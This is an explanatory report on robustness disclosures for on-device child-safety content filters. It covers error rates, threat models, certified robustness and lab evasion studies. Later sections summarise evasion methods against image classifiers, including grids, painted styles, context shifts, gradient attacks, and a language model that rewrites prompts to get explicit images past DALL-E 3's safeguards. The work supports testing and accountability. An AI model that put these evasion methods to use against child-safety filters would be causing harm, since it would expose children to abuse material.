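# Disclosing how well on-device harmful-content filters resist evasion

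## How filters on a phone work and what a robustness disclosure is

A harmful-content filter is software that checks pictures, video or text for material such as nudity, violence or abuse, and hides it or warns about it. Large online services usually run these checks on their own servers. Phones and tablets increasingly use an on-device classifier, a small AI model that scores an image or text for harmful content without sending it to a server. Most of these on-device filters exist to protect children. The UK plans to require them on children's devices, switched on by default, according to the UK Government's September 2026 press release, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*.

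Every classifier makes mistakes, and some people want to cause them. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier stays correct when someone changes the input to fool it. A robustness disclosure is a published statement of which such attacks testers tried on a filter, how they carried them out, and how often the attacks worked.

### From a picture to a verdict

A digital photo is a grid of coloured dots, each stored as three numbers. The phone's software resizes the grid to the dimensions the model takes as input and puts the numbers on a standard scale. The numbers then pass through a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The constants in that chain, called weights, are set by training. Developers feed the network many pictures that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and a training program adjusts the weights until the harmful ones tend to score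 high and the harmless ones low. The weights, rather than a rule someone wrote, determine how much bare skin counts as nudity, and the results can be odd. According to SafeToNet's *How HarmBlock Works*, a July 2026 engineering account of the company's nudity filter, pigs, hairless animals and skin-like textures sometimes set off the model during development.

Text is processed in a similar way. The software splits a message into words or parts of words, converts each piece into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a network in which neighbouring pieces affect one another. As a result, "kill" can get a different score in a threat than in a remark about a video game.

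The filter outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each category its developers chose. An early phone filter, described in *On-Device Content Moderation* (2021), sorted pictures into nude, semi-nude and safe, because its developers judged that semi-nudity was also unsuitable for a large part of the public. A filter with only two categories has to put a beach photo in one of them, and whether blocking that photo counts as an error depends on how the developers defined the categories.

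The software then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a picture that scores 0.83 triggers the filter and one that scores 0.79 passes. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful pictures but also stops more harmless ones. Harmless pictures vastly outnumber harmful ones on an ordinary phone, which gives makers a reason to be cautious about blocking. If a child scrolls past 2,000 harmless images in a day and the filter wrongly stops half a percent of them, the child is interrupted ten times. A test result therefore means little without the threshold that produced it. When SafeToNet had its model tested with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, the model flagged the whole sample as harmful "at the most protective operating point assessed", which may not be the setting used on phones sold in shops.

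Scores for video fluctuate as the camera moves or the user scrolls. SafeToNet's software therefore averages scores over short windows and looks for confirmation in repeated frames before it reacts. It also skips frames that have barely changed, to save battery. These steps are outside the model but, like its weights, they affect what gets through the filter.

The last step is the response, which can be to blur, block, delete or warn. In SafeToNet's design, the model only supplies a classification, and the surrounding device or app picks the response. Apple splits the work the same way for outside developers. Apple's *Detecting sensitive content in media and providing intervention options* describes an interface that gives an app a yes-or-no verdict and a category (nudity, or gore and violence), but no score. The app's developer decides whether to block the picture or put a warning in front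 of it.

### Three filters now in use

Communication Safety, Apple's filter for children, is on by default on iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple Watches for under-18s who use a Child Account in a Family Sharing group. It checks pictures and video in Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime, shared albums and a few other places, including some third-party apps when the child selects something to share. Apple (2026) announced in June that the filter would also "intervene to block gore or violent content", and Apple lists the new child safety features as available from 14 September. As Apple now describes it, the filter blurs the item, shows warnings and offers help, but does not always stop the child from viewing it. A child under 13 needs a parent's passcode to view the item if the parent has set one, while an older child can view it after the warnings. The filter does not detect gore or violence in live FaceTime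 calls.

Google's equivalent has two parts. The first is SafetyCore, a background service on Android phones that classifies content only when an app requests it, as Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* explains. The second is Google Messages, which uses the service to blur images and videos that may contain nudity and show a warning. Google turns these sensitive content warnings on by default for teenagers and for younger children under parental supervision. Unsupervised teenagers can turn them off, but for supervised children only a parent can do so, from another phone. Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users* shows that supervised children can still choose "Yes, view" after passing the warning. The service may spread to more apps. Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026), in *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes*, found signs that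 Google was preparing to build the warnings into Android's photo picker, the screen where users select pictures to share, though Google had not confirmed a launch.

HarmBlock, SafeToNet's filter, goes much further on the one phone considered here, the HMD Fuse, a children's phone that HMD launched in Britain in August 2025. HMD's *How does the HarmBlock AI function?* lists four functions: it stops the camera from capturing nudity, covers nudity on the screen, blocks websites that contain it, and deletes stored files that contain it. According to HMD's *How does HarmBlock AI block nude content*, an overlay normally covers the camera view less than a second after the software detects nudity, and if a picture is taken before then, a scan of the phone's storage should find and delete it. To check the screen, the software took a snapshot every six to seven seconds at launch, according to TechRadar's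 *HMD debuts the 'pornography incompatible' HMD Fuse kids' smartphone*. If that interval still holds, an image could appear and disappear between two snapshots without the model scoring it.

Filters differ widely in how much of a phone they cover. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* (2026) reports that, as of September, neither Apple nor Google blocked the taking or sending of nude images across the whole device. Even if their classifiers were equally good, a filter that warns in one messaging app could leave a child much more exposed than one that monitors the camera in every app.

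### Error, evasion and circumvention

Harmful material can reach a child past a filter for several unrelated reasons, and a test of one says little about the others.

Filters make mistakes even when nobody is trying to evade them. 404 Media's *Apple’s iMessage Scanning Flagged a Video of My Friend's Dog as Nudity* describes a video of a dog on her back having her chest rubbed, which Messages blurred as possible nudity. The video was flagged by the adult version of the feature, which Apple says uses the same technology as Communication Safety. Filters can also miss nudity. Google warns users that its filter may fail to detect some nude images, and HMD says that HarmBlock "cannot guarantee 100% accuracy".

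An evasion attack is a deliberate change to harmful content that makes a classifier pass it while people still recognise it. Blacking out a whole picture would defeat the classifier, but it isn't evasion because nobody could recognise the content. The change may look just like the ordinary effects of compression by a messaging app, screen glare or cropping. The difference is that an attacker can try one alteration after another and keep the one that works, whereas accidental changes happen without regard to the model. A filter that correctly classifies 98% of randomly blurred pictures may therefore do much worse when an attacker chooses the blur.

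Circumvention means avoiding the filter altogether, for example by using an app it does not cover or having it switched off. The classifier's quality is then irrelevant, because nothing gets scored. The simplest case is seeing images on someone else's device, which requires no technical trick. HMD's *World-first new smartphone designed for children blocks nude content from the camera* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 people aged 11 to 17, published by the phone company Vodafone for the launch of the Fuse, in which 27% said they had seen explicit images of someone at their school on a friend's device. Vodafone was selling the phone, so it had an interest in alarming figures, but this one, if anything, counts against the product, because a filter on a child's own handset cannot block images on a friend's.

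A teenager who taps through Apple's or Google's warnings belongs in none of these groups, because the classifier flagged the content correctly and the product let the user view it anyway. Counting such cases as misses understates the classifier's accuracy. If testers leave them out without saying so, however, they lead parents to underestimate what their children can see.

### Four rates and how they fit together

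Four numbers describe a filter's errors with and without an attacker. In a hypothetical example, testers run a filter on 1,000 harmful images and 10,000 harmless ones, then apply one attack to the harmful set.

| Rate | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of harmful items that the filter lets through, with nothing altered | 80 of 1,000, or 8% |
| Wrongful-block rate | Share of harmless items that the filter blocks | 50 of 10,000, or 0.5% |
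| Attack success rate | Of the harmful items caught when unaltered, the share that pass after the attack | 230 of 920, or 25% |
| Miss rate under attack | Share of all harmful items that get through once the attack is applied, including those missed anyway | 310 of 1,000, or 31% |

Engineers often call a miss a false negative and a wrongful block a false positive. They also report recall, or true positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate. The 2021 phone filter had a recall of 88% on its developers' own test images, so it missed 12% of the harmful ones.

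Two of the rates combine to give the miss rate under attack:

miss rate under attack = miss rate + (1 − miss rate) × attack success rate

Of the 1,000 harmful images, 80 pass the filter without an attack. An attacker needs to work only on the other 920, and the attack succeeds on a quarter of them, which adds 230. The total is 310 images, or 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 0.31 in the formula.

The formula assumes that items the filter misses unaltered will also be missed after alteration. This can fail in a mechanical test that alters every image, because the alteration may push a few of the missed images over the threshold, making the true figure lower than the formula gives. The assumption holds for a real attacker who can tell which images pass unaltered, since that attacker has no reason to alter them.

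Quoting the attack success rate alone can make a poor filter look good. For example, one filter might miss 2% of harmful images before any attack and have an attack success rate of 30%, while another misses 30% and has an attack success rate of 10%. Under attack, the second filter lets through more harmful images (37% against 31%) because it already missed so many, even though its attack success rate is a third of the first's.

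An attack success rate also needs the number of tries stated beside it. If each attempt on an image had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. Attempts on the same image are rarely independent, so the real figure could be much lower.

### Who would try, and with what

A threat model describes who the attacker is and what they know, can do and can spend. For children's phones, it has to cover attackers who have very little in common.

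A curious child wants to see or take a picture that the filter would stop. This attacker has no special skill but has the phone all day, sees immediately whether each attempt worked, and can copy methods that friends have found. The child has access to ordinary photo-editing apps but not to the model's scores or weights, and will often find it easier to circumvent the filter than to evade it.

A peer who sends an unwanted picture can alter it first but normally can't see how the recipient's filter handled it, unless the recipient tells them or they own a similar phone to test on. Peers may also press for pictures, and such pressure is common. One in five of the young people in Vodafone's survey had felt pushed to share an explicit image of themselves.

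An adult groomer has more time and money, can buy the same phone and rehearse on it, and may pose as somebody the child knows. In the same survey, 17% said this had happened to them. The adult can also coerce the child, including by telling them which app to use, and the child whom the filter should protect is then the one holding the camera. According to the UK Government, the Internet Watch Foundation found that 91% of the online child sexual abuse reports it counted in 2024 contained images that children had made themselves. The charity's removal service also received more reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to spread a victim's sexual images, with the number rising from 19 in 2022 to 394 in 2025.

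Somebody who distributes a ready-made tool for evading a filter may never contact a child. This attacker needs technical skill only to build the tool, and a curious child or a groomer can then use it without any. Because a rare ability can become common this way, a disclosure that considers only what a typical 12-year-old could devise will become outdated.

A filter is harder to protect when its model runs on the phone, because an attacker can have the device. A company that filters on its own servers can keep the model private, limit how often anyone submits a picture and look for suspicious patterns. SafeToNet acknowledges the problem, and says that it protects the model against extraction and limits the exposure of scores that could help an attacker to "optimise evasion". Privacy protections also make evasion harder to measure. Apple receives no signal when Communication Safety detects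 something, unless a child chooses to report it, and it forbids outside developers to send such results off the device. This benefits families, but it leaves the maker with almost no way of learning from daily use how often evasion succeeds, so deliberate testing is needed to find out.

### White-box, black-box and adaptive tests

Testers imitate these attackers by varying how much information they give themselves. In a black-box test, they can only submit inputs and see verdicts, which is roughly the position of the child or the groomer with a phone. Testers who see a score can tell whether an alteration helped a little, but with only a yes or no, such as Apple gives to outside apps, they can tell only whether it changed the verdict.

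In a white-box test, the testers have full access to the model's internals. They can calculate which small changes to a picture would lower its score fastest, while black-box testers have to find such changes by trial and error. White-box testing is a prudent way to simulate an attack by someone who builds evasion tools and has extracted a copy of the model from a phone. It also guards against false reassurance, since a filter may survive a thousand black-box attempts simply because the testers were unlucky or unimaginative.

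An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence being tested, and it can be white-box or black-box. HarmBlock, for example, checks repeated frames, but a test that feeds altered still pictures straight into the model skips that step. An adaptive tester would study the whole path from screen to overlay and check whether attackers could exploit the averaging itself. Defences tend to do well against attacks that predate them, so results from old attacks alone should carry less weight. Even a careful adaptive test gives only a lower bound on how often attackers can succeed, since a cleverer attack may do better.

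### What a disclosure adds

The HMD Fuse launched with claims about its filter, HarmBlock, but no robustness disclosure. HMD called HarmBlock the first protection tool that "children can't bypass", and SafeToNet's founder, Richard Pursey, told TechRadar that it "can't be removed, tricked, or worked around". Removal is a form of circumvention. HMD's *Can the HarmBlock AI be removed or circumvented?* says that the user cannot uninstall the filter or get round it with a VPN (software that reroutes a phone's internet traffic), and that only the parent's app can turn it off. "Tricked" is a claim about evasion. To support it, SafeToNet would have to say who tried to trick the filter, what access they had, how many attempts they made, and how many harmful images got through.

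An accuracy figure is no substitute for a robustness disclosure, because it normally comes from pictures that nobody has altered to beat the filter. It can also be high when the filter misses many harmful images. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, on harmful and harmless items together, so it depends heavily on the mix. If one image in a hundred is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing scores 99%. The effect is milder in real products but still visible. SafeToNet's filter, for example, has a headline accuracy of 97.78% and a miss rate of 7.2%. SafeToNet does say that it tested whether cropping, overlays, recolouring and several other changes could weaken the model's signal. Naming these types of attack is a start, but SafeToNet gives no success rate for any of them.

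A robustness disclosure differs from a report of a single vulnerability. A security researcher who finds a way past a filter typically tells the maker privately, with enough detail to reproduce it, and the maker tries to fix it. That report shows that the filter can fail, but not whether the trick works on one picture in a thousand or on most of them, and it goes out of date once the maker fixes the fault. A robustness disclosure gives failure rates over a whole test set, for a named version of the filter, at a stated threshold and against a stated threat model. It can leave out the instructions for evading the filter, because a parent or regulator doesn't need the exact crop, for example, to understand that cropping defeats the filter 5% or 50% of the time.

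## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee about evasion

Researchers can prove that a classifier will give the same result for a particular picture as long as nobody changes the picture by more than a set amount. Those amounts are tiny compared with the changes people can make while leaving the picture recognisable, so the proofs support only narrow claims about a filter.

### Why a small change can flip a verdict

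The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a raw score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, the weights average 0.001 ignoring their signs, and an explicit picture gets a raw score of 0.99. The usual formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts that score to a probability of 73% that the picture is explicit. The filter blocks at 50%, so it blocks this picture.

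Now an attacker who knows the weights shifts every value by 2 levels out of 255, too little for most people to notice. Values with a positive weight go down and values with a negative weight go up, so every shift lowers the score. Each has a minute effect, but there are a great many of them:

150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

The raw score falls from 0.99 to about −0.19, which converts to 45%, and the picture passes.

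Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out. If every weight were exactly 0.001 in size, their typical net effect would be about 0.003, nearly 400 times smaller than the worst case. A filter can therefore handle random noise well and still fail against a deliberately chosen change. The gap widens for larger images, because the worst-case effect grows in proportion to the number of values, while the random effect grows only with the square root of that number.

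Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), proposing that real neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. They built a quick attack on that assumption, and in one test a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Small shifts can add up, but that doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in the direction of such an attack than in random directions.

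### The worst case within an allowed set

The attacker's problem has a general form. Let f(x) be the filter's score for picture x, and let S be the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker looks for the change δ that gives the lowest score:

minimum of f(x + δ), over all δ in S

If the lowest score is above the threshold, no allowed change gets that picture past the filter. This guarantee covers only the changes in S. Researchers usually define S by limiting either the largest change to any single value or the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The 2-level shift above has a length of about 3.0.

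For a linear filter, division gives the exact length of the shortest change that brings a picture down to the threshold. With all weights 0.001 in size, that length is 2.55 for the example picture, or about 1.7 levels per value. This method doesn't work for deep networks. Exact checking is NP-complete for a common type of network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, and the time that known exact methods need can grow extremely fast with the network's size.

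Testers therefore settle for partial answers. A successful attack proves that the filter can fail on a given picture, while a certificate proves that no change in S can make it fail on that picture. When attacks find nothing and no certificate is available, nobody knows whether a change in S could make the filter fail.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing is a way of producing certificates for large networks. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the majority verdict. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the classifier calls a share p of the noisy copies explicit, and p is above one half, the majority verdict will survive any change shorter than

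R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left.

Altering the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the proof considers the worst case. Among all classifiers that label a share p of the original cloud explicit, the share falls most for a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift. After a shift of length d, that classifier still labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) explicit, which exceeds one half if d is less than R. Every other such classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

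With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, would alter each value by about a fifth of a level on the 0 to 255 scale. Since image files normally store whole levels, the certificate would cover a one-level change to about 6,700 of the 150,528 values. The 2-level shift in the linear example is more than nine times the certified radius. More noise can extend the radius, but it also obscures the picture. Sampling limits the radius too. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same verdict, the certified radius would be only about 4σ at 99.9% confidence.

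Turning a picture grey is a far larger change. A skin tone of 220 red, 170 green and 140 blue becomes about 182 in all three. A picture entirely of that tone would move a distance of about 51, some 160 times the certified radius, yet people easily recognise a nude in black and white. Cropping also changes most of the pixel values, because it moves the content to new positions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, likewise objects that people re-crop, re-encode and re-caption misinformation, and that certificates for small pixel changes cover none of these edits.

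Other kinds of change can have certificates too. For text, researchers can guarantee that a filter's verdict won't change under any substitution from a declared list of synonyms. For images, smoothing can cover some geometric changes, although *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) states that the available certificates "cannot capture every possible perturbation strategy". Greyscale needs no theorem, because a given conversion produces only one grey version of each picture and testers can run the filter on it.

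However, certifying that a filter cannot be evaded would require S to contain every altered version that a person would still recognise, and nobody has defined that set mathematically.

A certificate also guarantees only that a verdict is stable, not that it is right. If a filter wrongly passes a nude picture, a certificate may guarantee that the filter will keep passing that picture after small changes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an altered picture that has already fooled a classifier can receive a certificate. They worry that the word "guaranteed" will lead companies to drop other protections, and warn that attackers who can see certificates can use them to guide their search. A maker can reduce the second risk by publishing the share of test pictures it has certified and keeping each picture's radius private.

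### The best results so far

Most of the leading results come from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs that classifiers must sort into 1,000 categories. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares smoothed classifiers. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead uses networks with a fixed limit on how fast the score can change as the input changes. Dividing a picture's margin of safety by that limit gives a certificate that needs only a single run and holds with certainty rather than 99.9% confidence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for networks that have no certificates but have been tested against strong attacks.

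| Source of the result | Change allowed | Correct, unaltered | Correct despite any allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, best smoothed classifier | Length 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4%, certified |
| Same classifier | Length 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4%, certified |
| Hu and colleagues | Length 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2%, certified |
| Hu and colleagues, separately trained network | Length 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4%, certified |
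| Bunzel, most robust network listed | 4 levels per value, length up to about 6 | 78.8% | 62.1%, attacks tried so far |

The certified figures are lower bounds on robustness, since the classifiers may withstand more than anyone can prove, while the last figure is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one network classified 48.4% of images correctly under a single strong attack but only 42.4% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with the same images and the same limit on how much each could be altered.

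None of these percentages predicts how well a nudity filter would do, because it would choose between two or three categories, which is easier than choosing among 1,000. The trade-offs are more likely to apply to such a filter. The smoothed classifier in the table had certificates for none of the images at length 2.0. Doubling its noise raised that share to 24.0% but cut its accuracy on unaltered images to 56.0%.

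Smoothing would also be hard to run on a phone. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so the phone would have to run the classifier on many noisy copies of everything it checks. When Cohen and colleagues used only 100 copies, the vote was too close to call for 12% of pictures. Blocking all such pictures would annoy users, but letting them through would make evasion easier, because attackers would only need to make the vote close. The maker could certify its test pictures in a laboratory. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics card to certify one ImageNet picture, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing.

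Low certified figures don't prove that robust filters are impossible. Some theorems imply that small changes can fool every imperfect classifier, but *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that these theorems rely on assumptions about how images are distributed, and that failure is avoidable if each category occupies a small enough region. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimates that the best possible classifier might fail on as few as 6.3% of images when an attacker can shift each pixel value by up to 8 levels. It is unknown whether anyone could train such a classifier.

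### Adversarial training and its cost

The most widely studied practical defence is adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). For each training picture, the software searches for the allowed change that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that altered picture. Repeating this many times makes such changes harder to find. Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because the search can miss the worst change and the network may remain weak against kinds of change it wasn't trained on.

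Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying ordinary pictures. Bunzel examined 186 adversarially trained networks and compared nearly all of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the image collection and the size of change allowed, and was 8.5 points on ImageNet. In a filter, a loss of accuracy means more misses, more wrongful blocks or both.

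Adversarial training doesn't always make a network less accurate. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used it on networks that judge how alike two pictures look. One network's rate of agreement with people rose from 85.1% to 91.1%, and the approach also looked promising for detecting explicit images. A maker therefore has to measure how the training changes its own filter's accuracy, and a disclosure should give the miss rate and wrongful-block rate of the hardened version.

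### What random trials can show

Suppose testers alter pictures at random, run 300 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

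This holds only for changes drawn in the same random way. In the linear example, a random 2-level shift typically moves the score by 0.003, and the picture passes only if the score drops by 0.99. Random shifts would almost certainly all fail, whether a tester tried 300 or 300 million, but an attacker who knows the weights would succeed on the first attempt.

Random sampling is more useful when testers sample the pictures and choose the attack deliberately. If a fixed attack fails on all 300 randomly drawn explicit pictures, testers can say with 95% confidence that it would succeed on fewer than about 1% of similar pictures. A different attack might still succeed on most of them.

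### Claims that theory can support

No existing proof justifies saying that a filter "cannot be fooled", or using the word "impossible", as the UK government has. Even a perfect certificate for small changes would not cover crops, colour changes or new kinds of attack.

A maker can soundly claim that its filter "resists changes up to size X" if it has certificates. It needs to state how it measured size, what share of explicit test pictures the certificates cover, and with what confidence. For example, it might state that for 640 of 1,000 explicit test pictures, no change with a length below 0.5 gets the picture past the filter, with 99.9% confidence for each picture. The change is measured after the phone has resized the picture for the model, and the claim applies only if phones run the same classifier that was certified, including any vote over noisy copies.

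Any maker can support the claim that its filter "failed in n of N attempts", because the claim needs no certificate. If an attack succeeded on 12 of 300 pictures chosen at random from those the filter caught before they were altered, the attack's success rate was 4%, and the true rate for similar pictures is probably between 2% and 7%. The maker also has to describe the attack and say how many tries it allowed per picture.

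## Laboratory tests of image classifiers

Since no proof covers every change that leaves a picture recognisable, most evidence about evasion comes from experiments. Researchers have run these mainly on openly available classifiers rather than on the filters inside phones. Testers with full access to a classifier that has no special defence can get almost any image past it with changes too small for people to notice. Simple edits and newly generated pictures evade classifiers less reliably but take far less skill.

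### The steps of a sound test

Testers first define the threat model, including how many attempts they will make per image and how much they may alter the image. They should do this before seeing any results, or they may be tempted to leave out the most successful attacker.

Testers then need images with reliable labels. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used 158 search terms to collect 12,932 images from LAION-5B, a huge public index of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated art. Two of the researchers independently marked each image safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third voted where they disagreed. This left 10,146 usable images, of which 4,048 were unsafe, in 11 categories that included sexual, violent and hateful content.

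Unreliable labels limit how precise a test can be. The labellers in UnsafeBench agreed 78% of the time, so some of the errors counted against a classifier are disputes about definitions. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent or debatable labels in five popular test sets, and the maintainers of two have confirmed corrections. If 3% of a set's labels are wrong, it cannot be used to show that a filter misses only 1% of harmful images.

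Test results also depend on which images are used. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their AI-generated images came from a single generator, Stable Diffusion. Their collection also contains no sexual images of children, which are illegal to view or own, so the results may not apply to some of the images that matter most on a child's phone.

Next, the testers run the classifier on the unaltered images, at the threshold the product uses, to measure its miss rate and wrongful-block rate. Researchers often combine the two kinds of error into an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is calculated from the share of harmful images caught and the share of flagged images that are really harmful. The score doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. On hateful images, Qu and colleagues gave an F1 of 0.533 to Q16, a classifier for morally objectionable pictures, and 0.423 to GPT-4V,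 an older OpenAI model that answers written questions about images. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% of the hateful images, against 30.6% for Q16, but scored lower because it wrongly flagged 42.5% of harmless images, against 16.6% for Q16.

The testers can now try to evade the classifier, starting with the methods that demand least of an attacker.

| Family | What the tester does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
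| Ordinary handling | Recompresses, crops or screenshots the image | Nothing special |
| Simple edits | Deliberately changes the layout, colours or style | An editing app |
| New images | Generates harmful pictures in styles or scenes the classifier may not know | An image generator |
| Substitute-model attack | Works out a change on a similar model and tries it on the target | A similar model |
| Query-based attack | Adjusts the image repeatedly in response to the classifier's verdicts | Many tries |
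| White-box gradient attack | Calculates which small changes lower the score fastest | A full copy of the model |

A person then has to check that the altered images still show the harmful content, which can change the result a great deal. In one part of their study, Qu and colleagues made 360 variations of 40 unsafe pictures. After they removed the variations whose content had changed, 17 of the original pictures and 153 variations remained. Without this check, they might have counted many harmless variations as evasions.

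Finally, the testers should report the worst result for each image as well as the averages. Suppose three attacks each get 100 out of 1,000 images past a filter, for an average success rate of 10%. If the same 100 images get through every time, an attacker who tries all three attacks succeeds with 100 images. If each attack works on a different 100, the attacker succeeds with 300, or 30%.

### Ordinary handling and simple edits

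Ordinary image handling gives testers a baseline for comparison with attacks. Bao and colleagues point out that images often become blurred and lose resolution as people send them over networks, which can make harmful content harder to recognise automatically. For example, a filter might miss 10% of recompressed images even when nobody is trying to evade it.

Classifiers tend to work fairly well on randomly damaged images. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports the average confidence of NudeNet, a free nudity detector that many researchers use, on generated images with different amounts of random noise. It was 0.77 on clean images, 0.68 with moderate noise, and 0.51 and then 0.25 as the noise became heavy. These averages don't give the share of images that got through, but at an average of 0.51, a filter with a threshold of 0.50 could be missing a large part of the set.

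Simple edits are closer to what a child or a teenager's classmate might do. Bao and colleagues built their threat model around such tactics because they considered them unsophisticated but effective. Their examples include collages, harmful content confined to a small detail, and artistic styles.

Qu and colleagues measured two of these. They took seventeen realistic photographs that three classifiers had identified correctly, redrew them as oil paintings at six strengths, and separately arranged them in grids of four, nine or sixteen. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the painted style became stronger and the grid larger. Seventeen photographs are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, but the results show that classifiers trained only on real-world images can fail without any calculated attack.

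Grids probably work partly because the software shrinks the whole image to the model's input size, so each small picture loses detail. One remedy is to pick out regions of the image, enlarge them and check them alongside the full picture, as a system designed by Bao and colleagues does. On a phone, the extra checks would take time and battery power, and a maker would have to test whether they also led to more wrongful blocks.

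### New images in unfamiliar styles and scenes

An attacker can use an image generator to make new pictures instead of altering existing ones, and these may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A new picture has no unaltered version to compare it with, so testers can't calculate an attack success rate. They can report only the miss rate on the new set and describe how they made the pictures.

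UnsafeBench lets readers compare real and AI-generated images in the sexual category. LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V are vision-language models, which take a picture and written instructions and reply in words.

| Classifier | F1, real images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's nudity detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
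| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |

Five of the seven classifiers did worse on AI-generated pictures. MultiHeaded, trained only on AI-generated images, did better on them. This pattern suggests that classifiers struggle largely because generated images are unfamiliar, and that such images aren't inherently harder to classify. Qu and colleagues found that the sexual images classifiers missed included many AI-generated nudes in artistic styles or grids, while classifiers rarely missed realistic nudity in photographs. A maker could add generated images to its training data, but it would have to keep doing so as generators change.

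Whether some of these images count as misses depends on the definition of "unsafe." Qu and colleagues counted nudity as unsafe in any style, but they note that whether artistic nudity should count is an open question. A maker that wants its filter to allow classical paintings with nudity would have to label them as safe before testing the filter.

The scene around harmful content can affect whether a classifier catches it as much as the style does. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, studied "context shifts", which change harmless parts of a picture but keep the explicit content. For example, most classifiers easily block a nude person in an empty scene but may miss one among a group of clothed people. The researchers used AI tools to generate 36,000 varied harmful images and ran several classifiers on them, including the general-purpose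 models GPT-4o and Gemini. Depending on the classifier, between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images got through.

Xie and colleagues then trained a language model on the failures to rewrite new image descriptions so that the resulting pictures would be harder to detect. Rewriting made evasion up to six times as likely. This figure is hard to interpret without a starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 6% or from 15% to 90%. In a test on DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, rewritten descriptions increased the chance of getting an explicit image from zero to more than 50%.

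These tests concern the safeguards around image generators, so their percentages don't apply directly to a phone, but the underlying weakness probably does. GPT-4o and Gemini are far larger than anything a phone would run on every picture, and there is no obvious reason to expect a small classifier to interpret an unusual scene better than they do. A tester could find out whether a particular phone's filter has this weakness by running it on a similar set of images.

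### Attacks calculated from the model

A gradient measures how much the score would rise or fall if each pixel value changed slightly. White-box attacks use the gradient to lower the score until the verdict changes. Qu and colleagues tried three of these attacks on seven classifiers, changing each pixel value by no more than about 2.5 levels out of 255. The quick attack takes a single step, the long search recalculates the gradient many times, and the boundary search looks for the smallest change that alters the verdict. The researchers also added random noise for comparison. For four of the classifiers, the table gives the share of initially correct verdicts on real-world images that stayed correct.

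| Classifier | Random noise | Quick attack | Long search | Boundary search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 29.9% |
| LAION's detector | 99.9% | 60.3% | 0.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 100% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 41.3% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% | 72.5% |

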